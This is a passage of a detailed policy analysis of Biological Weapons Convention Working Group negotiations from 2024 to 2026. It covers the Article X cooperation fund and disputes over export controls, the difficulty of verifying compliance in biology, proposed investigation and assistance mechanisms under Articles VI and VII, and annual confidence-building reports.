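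Meyer disliked linking access to money, which he called "I pay, I go". He said somebody in the Amazon forest might have useful knowledge but no money to give. France then offered to drop observers' right to speak, so that they could only listen and make written submissions, and Australia said it could support that. India suggested sending non-state donors to the Advisory Group instead.

India's proposal seems the most promising. Donors would attend the meeting that approves the programme, but the Steering Group could assess applications without them present. The proposal would not satisfy Samoa, which wanted a way to follow how projects are chosen. To address this, the Steering Group could admit a non-member only while discussing that country's project. Delegates had not agreed on any version when the session closed.

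### What does Article X require of exporters?

Several delegations wanted the mechanism to discuss obstacles to cooperation, assess refused transfers and recommend ways to prevent further refusals, because money would not help a laboratory that could not get a licence to import its equipment. Others said these activities would interfere with their export controls.

Iran, Cuba, Niger, Venezuela, Togo and Belarus wanted to keep a paragraph with these tasks. Cuba argued that delegates could not honestly examine cooperation while ignoring what prevented it. Iran said that Article X had to be implemented in a full, effective and non-discriminatory way, and that a mechanism unable to examine refusals would fail that standard. Belarus added that discussing refusals would not take away any state's sovereign rights.

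Australia, the United States, Japan and Spain wanted to delete the paragraph. Australia described export controls as a legitimate way to meet the treaty's obligations, and said that a licensing system is not robust if the government cannot refuse a licence. It added that refusals concern the particular end user, not the country. Canada objected that the treaty "is not an export control regime". The Netherlands could accept a discussion of obstacles, but not an assessment of refusals.

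The October draft repeats statements from earlier Review Conferences that each side can cite. Six conferences said that states should not use Article III, which bans helping others to acquire weapons, to restrict transfers for permitted purposes. Three of them also called for effective national export controls, so that governments would authorise a transfer only if the intended use was permitted.

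These statements are compatible. A government may refuse to sell a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) if it has good reason to think the buyer will use it for weapons, but it should not use the treaty as a pretext to refuse a genuine vaccine maker. The dispute is over who judges whether the reason was good. Exporting states reserve that judgement for themselves, while Iran wants other states parties to examine it. The treaty does not settle this. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on cooperation under the treaty, notes that the treaty leaves each state party to interpret both the article's scope and the standard for complying with it.

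In a collective review, an exporter might have to reveal intelligence about a buyer to defend its decision. Without any review, however, an honest buyer may never learn what it must change to get a licence. Private consultations under Article V might help with individual cases, and the October draft notes that earlier conferences considered that article suitable for resolving such problems.

Sanctions on a whole economy are harder to defend as a precaution against biological weapons. Governments often impose them for reasons unrelated to biology, so an answer about one buyer's intentions does not address Iran's and Cuba's complaint.

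### The transfer paragraph of August 2026

Delegates made some progress on a separate paragraph among the recommendations on Article X. On 18 August Meyer asked India to consult on it, and India worked with a group that included Australia, France, Iran, Cuba and the United States. According to the United Nations transcript, India's delegate explained that the group had replaced the disputed terms with "restrictions and limitations" on transfers, a phrase from earlier Review Conferences, and had deliberately kept the wording vague.

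Two subparagraphs would set out what states should do. The first drew on Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers trade and technology for peaceful chemistry. The second used language from earlier Review Conferences on reviewing national measures. By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally accepted one subparagraph and the main paragraph, which had been reworded to recall what earlier conferences had agreed. The other subparagraph remained open, according to CBW Events.

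Delegations had more trouble with the parallel text on what the Advisory Group would discuss. Some wanted it to mention Article X, while others preferred a general reference to the treaty. They also disagreed over whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited", and some asked how much work voluntary reports on the subject would create. India presented a compromise on the last afternoon. The United States was not ready to accept the main paragraph while related parts were in brackets, according to the United Nations transcript.

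The wording accepted so far does not require any state to grant a licence or lift a sanction. It may still matter for the rest of the report, because Iran cited sanctions when it rejected most of the 2022 package. A text that lets Iran say the group has recognised the problem, while exporting states keep their controls, could remove one reason for blocking the other measures.

### Would the fund bring in new money?

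In December 2024, Guthrie of CBW Events suggested that one measure of the mechanism's success would be whether it attracted additional funding from donor countries. At the time, France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Russia were telling delegates about cooperation projects they had already financed.

The word "additional" matters because a donor could move $1 million from one of its existing laboratory programmes into the fund. The fund would look successful, but developing countries as a whole would have no more money than before. The October draft does not prevent this, because it has no rule about where a contribution comes from. It does require checks for duplicate projects, but those would only stop two donors from paying for the same course.

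Applying the test requires knowing what each donor spent before the fund existed and what it spent afterwards, inside and outside the fund. In August delegates agreed on wording that encourages states to send the Advisory Group information on their Article X work every two years. These reports could supply the figures if donors included their spending, but so few states have reported until now that there may be no reliable baseline.

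The dispute over donors affects Guthrie's test. The Dutch statement is the clearest public evidence that the rules could change how much a government gives, and it suggests that excluding the EU would cost the fund a national contribution as well. Foundations and companies might also bring money that had not previously gone to projects under the treaty. Read literally, the test would not count their contributions, because it refers only to donor countries. It would make more sense to count new money from any source.

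The fund could also be useful without increasing total funding. Donors that run their own programmes can choose partners they already know. With a common fund, a small state without close ties to a donor could propose its own project and have a group of states from every region consider it. That benefit would have to justify the cost of the Steering Group's meetings and support staff, which states parties would pay even in a year when donors gave very little.

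## Can states agree on how to check compliance?

States parties have agreed to keep discussing verification, but not on how to verify compliance. The draft report would create an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, which every state party could join. By February 2026, according to CBW Events, there was a clear consensus that the 2027 Review Conference should set up this group. In December 2024, one delegate had described the position to Guthrie as "agreement on aspiration". Since then, delegates have settled more of the new group's agenda, but they have not agreed on any of the methods it might recommend.

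### Why counting does not work

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on material balances, comparing how much uranium or plutonium enters a plant with how much leaves and how much remains. If the figures do not add up, someone may have diverted the missing material to a weapon. Inspectors can do something similar with the ingredients of chemical weapons.

The method fails in biology because living organisms reproduce and die, as delegates pointed out in the December 2024 debate that CBW Events summarised. Suppose a technician takes a single bacterium from a laboratory's collection. No inventory would show that one cell was missing from a vial of billions. Under ideal conditions, with cells dividing every half hour, that bacterium would become 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14, cells in a day. A typical bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so the cells would weigh about 280 grams in total.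 In practice, growth slows when the cells run short of food and space, and a producer would need a suitable tank and plenty of nutrients.

The owner could also kill a batch with heat before inspectors arrived and start again later from another vial. Inspectors who counted a laboratory's germs would therefore learn little about what it made last month or could make next week. They would have to look at the size of its tanks, its other equipment, records and customers, and judge whether these fit the peaceful purpose the owner describes.

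Governments differ on how certain that judgement must be. CBW Events' *Fifth Session, third day* (2024) records several delegations' definitions of verification. Australia, quoting a 2008 UN report, described it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. The United States said verification exists when there is "sufficient confidence" that the measures can determine whether actions are compliant. A system of declarations and visits that left some doubt would count as verification under the Australian definition, but might not under the American one. This helps explain how governments can all say they favour verification and still reject one another's proposals. Delegates generally accept that no system would be perfect, but they have not said how much doubt they could tolerate.

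### What VEREX found

The only official technical study of how to check compliance is more than thirty years old. VEREX, a group of government experts that states parties created in 1991, conducted it over four sessions in 1992 and 1993. VEREX's *Report* (1993) identifies 21 potential measures, including off-site measures such as declarations and satellite images, and on-site measures such as taking samples and interviewing staff.

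The experts adopted the report by consensus. The United States took part, with a delegation led by an official from its arms control agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993). The experts found that some of the 21 measures would help to strengthen the treaty, and that "appropriate and effective verification could reinforce the Convention". They did not say that a system would need all of the measures. Delegates in the present Working Group broadly accept that no single technique would be reliable enough on its own.

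VEREX did not examine alleged use of biological weapons, which was a large gap. A delegate pointed this out at the BWC Special Conference of 1994, which a majority of states parties had requested after reading the VEREX report. Biotechnology has also changed enormously since then. When Meyer opened the verification debate in December 2024, he said nobody had formally studied the scientific and technical side of verification since 1993.

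### What declarations, visits and investigations could show

The BWC Special Conference's *Non-paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) lists declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important elements of a future system for checking compliance. Delegates still think mainly in these terms. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) reports a shared view at the Sixth Session that verification should begin with declarations. Each government would collect data on its own laboratories and production plants and send the data to an international body for evaluation. Delegates said less about what the body should do next, and their views differed.

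Suppose a government declares a factory that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle, with two fermenters of 1,000 litres each. Analysts could compare the factory's capacity with the size of the country's herds and its vaccine exports. If the factory could make fifty times as much vaccine as anyone was buying, the analysts would have reason to ask questions.

A declaration cannot reveal a factory that the government leaves out. But if declarations were compulsory, leaving out a factory would itself be a breach, which would be much easier to prove than an intention to make weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors had this advantage in Syria.

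Visitors to the vaccine factory could check whether it matched its declaration. They might find a mill for grinding dried bacteria into a breathable powder, which an injected vaccine doesn't need. But with enough warning, the operator could remove the mill. An honest company might also worry that visitors would learn its trade secrets. At the Third Session, one delegation spoke against routine inspections of industry and others supported them, according to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023).

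An investigation starts from a specific suspicion, such as that the government is running a second, undeclared factory. Investigators could go to that site with particular questions. They would need fast access, and someone would have to decide whether the suspicion justified sending them.

### Who would investigate an alleged attack?

If people living near the factory caught anthrax, investigators would have to work out whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Delegates acknowledged in 2024 that this can be difficult. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, which made the Soviet explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak plausible to some outsiders for years.

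The treaty's own procedure for investigations, set out in Article VI, goes through the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto them. In December 2024, at least one delegation said it was unacceptable that some states could shield themselves this way. CBW Events reports a suggestion the following week that a verification system should apply to all states, with none able to use Article VI to avoid it.

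In 2022, Russia proposed an expert group to write guidelines for Article VI investigations. The group would have met for two weeks a year and worked by consensus, according to the Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*. Such guidelines could prevent arguments about procedure after an outbreak, when evidence may be disappearing, but they would not remove the Security Council veto.

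The alternative is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which does not require a Security Council vote. In August 2025 delegates agreed that a verification system would need some way to investigate alleged use. Some delegates insisted that nothing should affect the Secretary-General's mechanism until the new system was in force. This caution seems justified, because states parties could spend years negotiating a new system and then fail to adopt it, as they did in 2001.

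### What governments have proposed

UNODA lists papers from states with differing positions for the Third Session, in December 2023. Iran called for a legally binding instrument to strengthen compliance. China wrote about a verification mechanism "under New Circumstances". Russia submitted one paper on the concepts and methods of a possible mechanism and another on the experience of VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group, the body that negotiated the failed protocol. The United States described its general approach to the Working Group. Nine countries, including Kenya, Norway, Singapore and Uruguay, jointly suggested what to consider when reopening the subject of verification.

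At the Fifth Session a year later, Russia addressed the practical side of on-site verification. France, with Belgium, Hungary, Morocco and the United Kingdom, presented a paper on establishing "a common basis to consider verification", a phrase from its title in CBW Events' catalogue. Germany and Switzerland also presented papers. In the debate, the Swiss delegation described verification as a process with three parts: declarations and visits, an assessment of the results, and further measures if doubts or suspicions remain.

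The most concrete new idea came from the United States, which proposed "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and to the laboratories with the highest level of protection in each country. The visits would improve understanding of what these places do and might encourage cooperation between them. They could also replace routine verification visits. When another delegation suggested making them voluntary, the United States replied that they would not be. Several delegations welcomed the idea as a starting point but wanted more detail. (A later American proposal would use artificial intelligence for verification.)

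Familiarization visits would reach some of the places where legitimate research looks most like weapons work. Because they would largely avoid commercial plants, they would also avoid most of the risk to business secrets that the United States cited in 2001. But the vaccine factory in the example would receive no visit, although its fermenters could produce far more bacteria than most research laboratories. The proposal would therefore leave a serious gap if it replaced routine visits.

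### The Friends' three criteria

The Friends of the Chair for verification, Alonso Martínez of Mexico and Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested in 2023 that any new arrangement should be "politically palatable", "technologically feasible" and "financially viable and sustainable".

Permanent monitoring equipment on every large fermenter might be feasible, but it would be expensive and many companies would resist it. Routine visits to a sample of factories would cost less, but under the consensus rule a single government could still block them.

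None of the criteria covers whether a measure would catch a violator. Governments could adopt brief visits, announced months ahead, that were cheap, easy to run and acceptable to all of them because the visits posed no threat to any government. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft addresses detection in a separate paragraph, which requires methods that can provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" in good time. It also says that the measures should not harm states' security, intellectual property or economic development. Much of the new group's work would be weighing these aims against each other.

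### What the new group would do

Under the October draft, the open-ended working group would "develop with a view to establishing" compliance and verification measures, including "possible legally-binding measures". The measures should build confidence in compliance and help to detect and deter violations. The group would consider their political, legal, technical, institutional and financial aspects. Its list of issues, which delegates have since revised, covered:

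- on-site and off-site methods that are practicable, proportionate and affordable;
- compulsory declarations, and how they would fit with the existing annual reports;
- new science that could make verification easier or harder;
- combinations of measures that would give better evidence than each one alone;
- the institutions required, possibly including a dedicated organisation;
- ways to investigate suspected violations quickly while protecting security and business secrets;
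- training for experts in every region.

The draft also encourages governments to test measures voluntarily, in close cooperation with industry, and to report the results to the group. Trial visits could supply evidence the debate has lacked, such as how long a team needs to understand a vaccine plant and which records a company refuses to show. They could also give some practice to experts from countries with little experience of inspections.

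The group would meet for 20 days a year, a figure still in brackets in October 2025, and would cost an estimated $600,000 a year. Over four years, it would have 80 days for one subject, whereas the present Working Group has had 60 days for seven. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states parties called a Special Conference earlier.

Delegates also disagree about how the new group should make decisions. Unlike the present Working Group's mandate, the October draft expressly requires consensus only for the final report. Some delegations want the new group to make every decision by consensus, which worries others. Guthrie noted in August 2025 that the few states arguing most strongly for consensus included some that had recently blocked it.

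### Must every measure be legally binding?

The draft borrows the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" from the 2022 mandate. When delegates discussed it in February 2026, some objected, as they had in 2022, that no effective verification system is voluntary. They argued that a legal ban needs legally binding checks. A government hiding a weapons programme could decline a voluntary visit without breaking any rule.

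Other delegations replied that a system could have a binding core and additional non-binding measures. The core could include compulsory declarations and investigations, for instance, while governments exchanged advice on laboratory oversight voluntarily. The non-binding measures could also start sooner, because a binding protocol would apply only to the countries that joined it, and many would need their parliaments' approval first.

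Supporters of a protocol have reason to distrust this offer, because governments might adopt the easy voluntary measures and never return to the difficult binding ones. Iran made a similar argument in 2016 against a busy programme of meetings. Voluntary measures may still be useful, but this risk is a reason to agree on the binding core before, or together with, the rest.

In 2023 the two sides were closer than they sounded, because no delegation said that binding measures were unnecessary. That may no longer be true. In February 2026, after delegates proposed several amendments to the paragraph, Meyer asked Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands to consult them. Blaauw concluded that the original wording was still the best basis for further work. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events.

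The same phrase was probably why Russia refused on 18 August to accept parts of the science text. A United Nations transcript shows that Russia was waiting for paragraph 16 of Annex I, which had contained the disputed words in February. Two days later, the Dutch facilitator of the small group on verification still listed the legal status of future measures among the unresolved problems.

### Should the talks restart from the 2001 text?

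Some governments want to return to the protocol that the Ad Hoc Group was negotiating when the talks collapsed. They can argue that the group's 1994 mandate has never lapsed and that discarding more than six years of work would be wasteful. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby quote, already called for reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory measures covering all relevant facilities and activities.

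A working paper at the 2022 Review Conference proposed resuming negotiations on a protocol with an effective verification mechanism (United Nations, 2022). The protocol would take account of modern science and list dangerous microbes, toxins and specialised equipment. Lists are useful in a declaration system because laboratories have to know what to report. The European Union told the 1994 conference that negotiators had to address how far verification required lists. But a list would weaken the treaty if governments treated it as the limit of the ban, since Article I also covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made.

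Opponents of returning to the protocol text prefer to start with a new one. Meyer reminded delegates in 2024 that biotechnology and vaccine production had expanded greatly since 2001, and that states parties had still disagreed on many fundamental issues in the protocol text. If states began a new negotiation with that text, they would face the same disagreements, along with the American objections that ended the earlier talks.

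Few delegations in 2024 insisted on using an old text as the starting point, and those who wanted to start afresh accepted that the earlier work held lessons. Others doubted that states parties needed to decide the matter, because any delegate could propose an old idea that still seemed useful. The October draft takes roughly this approach. It lets the new group decide which earlier measures to reconsider or adapt, and it repeats that the group would not replace the 1994 mandate. Letting the group decide seems sensible for technical measures, such as the practice inspections that several delegations wanted to revive. Keeping the 1994 mandate leaves governments free to argue later that it obliges everyone to negotiate a protocol.

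### Should verification cover Article X?

In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected, for different reasons.

Some states wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which in practice includes cooperation under Article X. Russia had already called for a protocol that broad. Supporters can argue that states parties accepted the treaty as a whole, and that if inspectors checked only for weapons, developing countries would have to open their laboratories without being able to check whether richer countries were sharing technology.

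An inspector who finds a hidden weapons stockpile has found a violation, but there is no agreed figure for how much a country must share. A country could also use a dispute over a refused export licence as an excuse to refuse an inspection.

Other critics opposed the American proposal on security grounds. If verification covered only Articles I and II, it might miss a government that kept no weapons itself but secretly supplied another country with equipment to make them, in breach of Article III. Compliance also involves Article IV, which obliges states to prevent violations on their territory. A reviewer could start checking this by reading a country's laws, without visiting a laboratory.

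The Friends of the Chair suggested in 2024 that positive obligations might require different measures from prohibitions. Delegates also raised the possibility of assessing compliance with Article X by means other than verification. Separate treatment looks like the most workable solution. Inspectors could check the prohibitions, while the proposed cooperation mechanism reviewed what states had done under Article X. This would not satisfy a government that wanted the same consequences for failing to meet Article X as for breaking a prohibition.

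Delegates found a partial compromise on 21 August 2026. All of them already accepted that a verification system should cover Article I, so the Dutch-led small group used that article to rewrite two open subparagraphs in the new group's list of issues. In the United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator explains that three new subparagraphs follow the structure of Article I. They cover the activities it prohibits; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The small group had kept the wording general to avoid prescribing too closely what the experts should discuss. Meyer asked delegates not to load it with new words. Nobody objected, and the text became green.

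The new wording lists subjects for the experts to discuss but no methods for verifying them. On quantities, for instance, the experts would have to consider how much of a dangerous bacterium a vaccine maker can justify keeping, when the company could grow far more within a day. The listed subjects come from Article I, but the wording leaves open whether verification should extend beyond it, so supporters of a wider system can raise Article X again in the new group. They may raise it sooner. The day before the compromise, Meyer said he had "no doubt" that delegations would reopen green text in December, according to another United Nations transcript.

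## What help would an attacked country receive?

If a country suffered a biological attack today, it would depend mainly on the help that other governments and health agencies chose to send. Article VII requires states parties to assist a member endangered by a violation of the treaty, but only after the Security Council decides that such a violation has occurred. No country has ever asked for help under the article. The draft report would give governments a model request, a database of available help and a website where they could find it, but would leave the Council's role unchanged.

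### Why no country has used Article VII

This is partly because biological attacks have been rare, but also because the article is hard to use. Its single sentence does not explain how a state should ask for help or how the Council should decide.

The Council's role goes back to a British draft of 1969, according to The Trench's *Operationalising BTWC Article VII*, the preface to a short book that the Implementation Support Unit published in 2022. The preface says that it makes little sense today to wait for the Council's decision before sending emergency aid. States parties have agreed that assistance under Article VII means humanitarian rather than military help, and that governments may provide it before the Council decides, so aid can start while the cause of an outbreak is still unknown. The Council's decision determines only whether states parties have to help.

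To make that decision, the Council would need evidence that the danger came from a breach of the treaty. Article VII does not specify what evidence is enough or who should collect it. The treaty has no network of designated laboratories like the OPCW's, so a neutral laboratory abroad might have to confirm the findings of the victim's scientists. Any permanent member could veto the decision, as with a complaint under Article VI. The Council would not have to name a culprit, but finding a violation would almost certainly raise the question of who had committed it.

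It is also unclear which attacks would qualify a country for help. CBW Events explains that nobody can use a biological weapon without first possessing one, so any use must result from a violation of the treaty. This reasoning works when a state party made the weapon, but it is less certain when the attacker is a terrorist group or one of the few countries outside the treaty, since the treaty binds neither.

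A government might hesitate for political reasons too. Between 2016 and 2019 the Implementation Support Unit ran three tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined emergency. According to The Trench, some were reluctant to invoke Article VII because they did not know what steps to take or what would follow. They worried most about escalation. A deliberate release of a pathogen amounts to an act of war, so a request for medical help could also look like an accusation. States parties also have not settled what they would do themselves once the UN Security Council had the request, or who would declare the crisis over.

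### What governments proposed in 2024

The Working Group spent the first half of its Fourth Session, in August 2024, on these problems. Delegates already had four working papers when they arrived, and CBW Events summarised them.

South Africa had worked for years on guidelines for requesting assistance. Its paper included a checklist of information that a government could send with its request, so that others would quickly know what it needed. Many delegations supported the guidelines and stressed that they would be voluntary.

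France and India wanted a database that would cover emergency aid, containment of the disease and recovery. Their idea had broad support, and some delegates thought the 2016 Review Conference had approved it in principle. Others asked whether the new database would duplicate the existing one for cooperation under Article X.

Russia proposed mobile biomedical units, including laboratories that could travel to an outbreak. Other delegations were reluctant, and cost seems to have been the main reason. The units would cost far more than the other proposals, most of which required little money from the treaty's budget. New units would also need to offer something that the emergency medical teams in an existing World Health Organization (WHO) programme could not. Representatives of that programme briefed the session.

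The United States and 11 co-sponsors instead reviewed the unanswered questions about how a state would activate Article VII. After the debate, delegations still disagreed about the most important one, the role of the Security Council. The United Kingdom submitted a fifth paper on the opening day, describing the help Britain could offer.

Some delegations wanted to deal with Article VII in a comprehensive, legally binding agreement, while others preferred measures that could improve assistance sooner. A few mentioned a separate Article VII mechanism. Guthrie doubted that many delegations wanted one, because the science and cooperation mechanisms were already taking so long.

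CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance* (2025) records that delegates returned to the subject a year later in an informal exchange led by Danish and Argentine Friends of the Chair. In the October 2025 draft, the Working Group recommended South Africa's guidelines and the French and Indian database. Russia's mobile units were among the kinds of help that governments could list in the database. The country offering a unit would operate and pay for it, so the treaty would bear no cost, but there would be no assurance that any units would exist. The draft did not resolve the disagreement over the Council.

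### An outbreak of uncertain origin

Suppose 40 people in a port city fall ill with pneumonic plague, a lung infection that spreads from person to person. Wild rodents in the country carry plague, so doctors assume the outbreak is natural. The health ministry can ask WHO and neighbouring governments for antibiotics and protective equipment without invoking Article VII.

Three weeks later, the national laboratory finds that the bacteria do not match any known local strain. A traveller may have brought them from abroad, they may have escaped from a laboratory, or someone may have released them on purpose. The delay in this example is realistic. The Trench estimates that several weeks or even months could pass between the first signs of an outbreak and the suspicion that something is wrong, by which time a large relief effort would probably be under way.

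Under the existing rules, an attacked country can accept aid as it would in any epidemic, without accusing anyone. It can also invoke Article VII by sending a request to the Security Council, although states parties have not agreed on what the request should contain. If the Council decides that a violation endangered the country, every state party must provide or support assistance. Article VII sets no minimum, so a government might claim that a small shipment of masks is enough. If a permanent member vetoes the decision, or the evidence remains inconclusive, no state party is required to help under Article VII, but willing governments still can.

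Invoking the article could even complicate the relief effort. Once the outbreak became a security matter, relief organisations might have to consider whether their staff could stay. The Trench also suggests that nearby peacekeepers might have to go on higher alert before they could release certain protective equipment. Scientists would need permission to send samples across borders, and they would need a record of everyone who had handled the samples so that others could trust the results.

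Under the October draft, the country would be better prepared when the first patients arrived. It would have a national contact point for assistance, and its officials might already have practised their response in an exercise. They could search the database for a mobile laboratory or a team of specialists. The draft does not require a Security Council decision first, and it allows governments to offer help for both preparedness and response. If the officials later suspected an attack, they could use the voluntary guidelines as a template for their request to the Council.

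These measures could save days in finding help and writing the request. They would not make the Council's decision faster or less political. The database would not guarantee help either, because every offer in it would be voluntary. A neighbour that had listed a mobile laboratory might keep it at home if it feared the plague would cross the border.

### Should emergency aid be separate from cooperation?

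Russia has long wanted a clear distinction between cooperation under Article X and preparation for emergency aid under Article VII. According to CBW Events, most delegations think that work under each article strengthens the other, and they do not mind activities that serve both.

There is a legal case for Russia's position, because Article X applies at all times, while the duty in Article VII depends on a violation. Mixing the two could also hide gaps. A donor might count its routine laboratory training as emergency preparedness and have nothing to send in a crisis. Donors might also pay for a developing country's defences against an unlikely attack but not for treating the diseases its people already have.

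The majority bases its case on how outbreaks unfold. In the plague example, the country needs the same diagnostic tests and hospital beds whatever the cause, and for the first three weeks nobody has reason to think of Article VII. A laboratory that donors equipped under Article X would be the first to notice that the strain was unusual. In 2024, CBW Events reported a widespread view that effective measures against natural disease are perhaps the most important defence against biological weapons.

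For practical tools such as databases and laboratories, the majority has the better argument, because a government cannot wait to learn the cause of an outbreak before seeking help. The legal distinction still matters for determining which states are obliged to do what. The October draft is compatible with both views. It calls on states parties to identify the "differences, linkages and synergies" between the articles, and states that stronger health systems would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks.

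### Four paragraphs, one package

This disagreement came up again in February 2026, when delegates negotiated paragraphs 5, 30, 36 and 45 of Annex I together. Paragraph 5 dealt with offers of help under Article X and paragraph 36 with offers under Article VII. Paragraph 30 seems to have covered an online platform for exchanging information, and paragraph 45 the portal that would bring these tools together. Several of the paragraphs had similar wording, so delegations did not want to accept one before seeing the others.

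On Monday 9 February, Husham Ahmed's small group proposed a unified portal that would combine the Article X database, the planned Article VII database and the exchange platform. The plague-stricken country would then need to look in only one place, whichever article applied. The portal would also address much of the earlier concern about duplicate databases.

The group split the costs so that voluntary contributions would pay to set up the tools and the portal, and assessed contributions would pay to run them. The October draft would have funded the portal from assessed contributions and the Article VII database from both kinds. Under the new arrangement, the portal might never open if no government volunteers to pay for building it, but once open, it will not have to close because a donor has lost interest.

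The portal would still depend on what governments put into it. Offers and requests in the Article X database have increased over the years, but some states parties consider the database underused, and Iran has called it "inefficient", as CBW Events noted in 2024.

On Tuesday, delegates argued over whether the paragraphs should list the kinds of help a country could offer. Some preferred a general phrase, such as "deployable capabilities relevant to the Convention". Few thought the long list ideal, but it recognised countries that had put political effort and money into particular offers. One delegate suggested moving the details to a footnote, but another warned that this would lead to many more footnotes. Ahmed's group met for the rest of the morning, and he returned with a text that he said left everyone "equally unhappy" and favoured no specific initiative.

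By Wednesday delegates were arguing over only a few words. A United Nations transcript shows that they readily accepted two additions, a reference to Article X and the word "national" before "law enforcement". They then disagreed about a sentence in paragraph 5 that described the listed forms of help as illustrative examples. Russia wanted to call them examples of "deployable capabilities". Germany objected that Article X covers more than things a country can send to an emergency. It gave the example of a hospital room it had equipped for intensive care in an African country, which would not be moved to the next outbreak. The United Kingdom and Norway also preferred Ahmed's wording.

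Russia asked to leave its version in brackets and discuss paragraph 30 first. It did not object to treating the four paragraphs as a package, but reserved the right to come back to paragraph 5. France said it had reached the limit of its flexibility but could not give a final answer yet, because its experts were busy with a G7 meeting in Paris. Canada could accept the package, but expected other delegations to show flexibility elsewhere in return. Delegates adopted all four paragraphs *ad referendum* the next day, after minor edits and added cross-references.

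Work on the subject continued outside the negotiations. UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), prepared with American support, presents findings from an international workshop in May 2026 and a tabletop exercise in July at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. It also covers the provisional adoption of the group's recommendations on Article VII.

Export licensing is one obstacle to emergency aid. A country could find the diagnostic equipment it needed in the portal and still have to wait for the supplier's government to license the export. A different part of the draft deals with sanctions and refused exports, and CBW Events reported that delegates discussing that text in August 2026 noted its relevance to Article VII.

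## What would change in national reporting and national law?

The treaty's only formal tool for openness between governments is the annual report that states parties agreed in 1986 to exchange. The draft report would help more governments submit their annual reports and would start a regular review of the reporting forms, but it would not change the forms. Its recommendations on national law mostly repeat earlier advice.

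### What governments report

A full report has a cover sheet and six forms. It describes the previous calendar year, and governments should send it to the Implementation Support Unit by 15 April.

| Form | What a government reports | Changes that Russia or the United Kingdom wants |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | High-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes | Russia would add military biomedical work abroad; the UK would expand the form |
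| **B** | Unusual outbreaks of disease | |
| **C** | Policy on publishing biological research | |
| **E** | Laws, regulations and other national measures | The UK would expand the form |
| **F** | Past offensive and defensive weapons programmes | |
| **G** | Factories that make vaccines for people | Russia would add animal vaccines; the UK would expand the form |

States parties deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011, but they have made no major changes to the reporting forms since 1991. So no form covers, for example, companies that make DNA to order.

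Governments submitted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024 (Guthrie 2025). By early December 2025 they had submitted 117, another record, but 72 of the 189 states parties had sent nothing that year. According to a United Nations transcript, Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the number of states that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that 63 states had reported in each of the past six years. About two-thirds of the reports that year were open only to other states parties.

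Few officials seem to read other countries' reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 of the treaty's national contact points. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at the reports, while 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Reports can hardly build confidence if nobody reads them. Of those who answered, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports together.

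Switzerland wanted the unit to go beyond counting reports and describe trends in their content. Iran asked where the information would come from and opposed any use of open sources, meaning published material outside the reports. Bhutan supported the idea as long as nobody used the results to rank countries on compliance. The Working Group's October 2025 draft would have the unit compile "factual information" that could help states parties identify trends themselves.

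### More reports or fuller ones?

Longer reporting forms would tell governments more about one another, but they would take more time to fill in, and some countries might stop reporting. Shortening the forms could bring in more reports, each with less information. Delegates have discussed this trade-off for years without agreeing on what "strengthening" the system would mean.

The survey suggests reporting is already a burden. A third of the contact points spent more than two weeks on their country's report. Almost half said they needed guidance or significant help, and 42 per cent had been doing the job for only one or two years. Feakes added that many contact points have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan told delegates that small states lack technical capacity more than political will, and asked that any review of the forms draw on small states' experience.

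Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach to reporting. A country that has a list of its laws but has never surveyed its laboratories could submit Form E now and Form A in a later year. Feakes said the first report is the hardest, so an easier start could help considerably. The United Kingdom noted that the unit's online system already allows partial reports. The October draft would make this approach official as an interim measure for states that have difficulty, while keeping complete reports as the aim.

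Some governments may submit only one form. If a one-form report counts the same as a complete one, the annual total could keep rising while the reports become less informative. The unit could avoid this by publishing the number of complete reports alongside the total.

The October draft also recommends training, a network of experts to help with reports and an online system that is easier to use. The unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 states parties since 2022, largely with voluntary contributions. Feakes warned that the recent gains could be reversed if donors stopped paying. The draft would fund regular courses from assessed and voluntary contributions. Iran preferred online courses because they cost less. Meyer agreed and suggested holding any in-person courses in the regions rather than in Geneva.

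States parties would review the forms once every five-year cycle, starting at the 2027 Review Conference. These reviews might ease the trade-off if states treated each form separately. The United Kingdom suggested simplifying the cover sheet while expanding Forms A, E and G. Governments could also save time by reusing information they already send to other international bodies. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the Friends of the Chair for the topic thought in 2023 that harmonising reports in this way could help.

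### Do states have to report?

In 1986 the Review Conference decided that states parties "are to implement" the measures. Some governments take this as a political commitment to report every year, while others regard the reports as completely voluntary. Delegates largely restated these positions in August 2025. Guthrie records that several speakers proposed to end the argument by making the reports mandatory.

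Mandatory reporting would give other governments firmer grounds to complain about a missing report, but it would do little for a contact point who cannot get figures from the agriculture ministry. States parties would probably also need a new legal instrument, which would bring them back to the dispute over a protocol. Switzerland suggested a slower route, in which negotiators would consider turning some of the forms into legally binding declarations if they later designed a verification system. For now, the reports remain separate from verification because states parties did not design them to test compliance.

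### Military work abroad and voluntary visits

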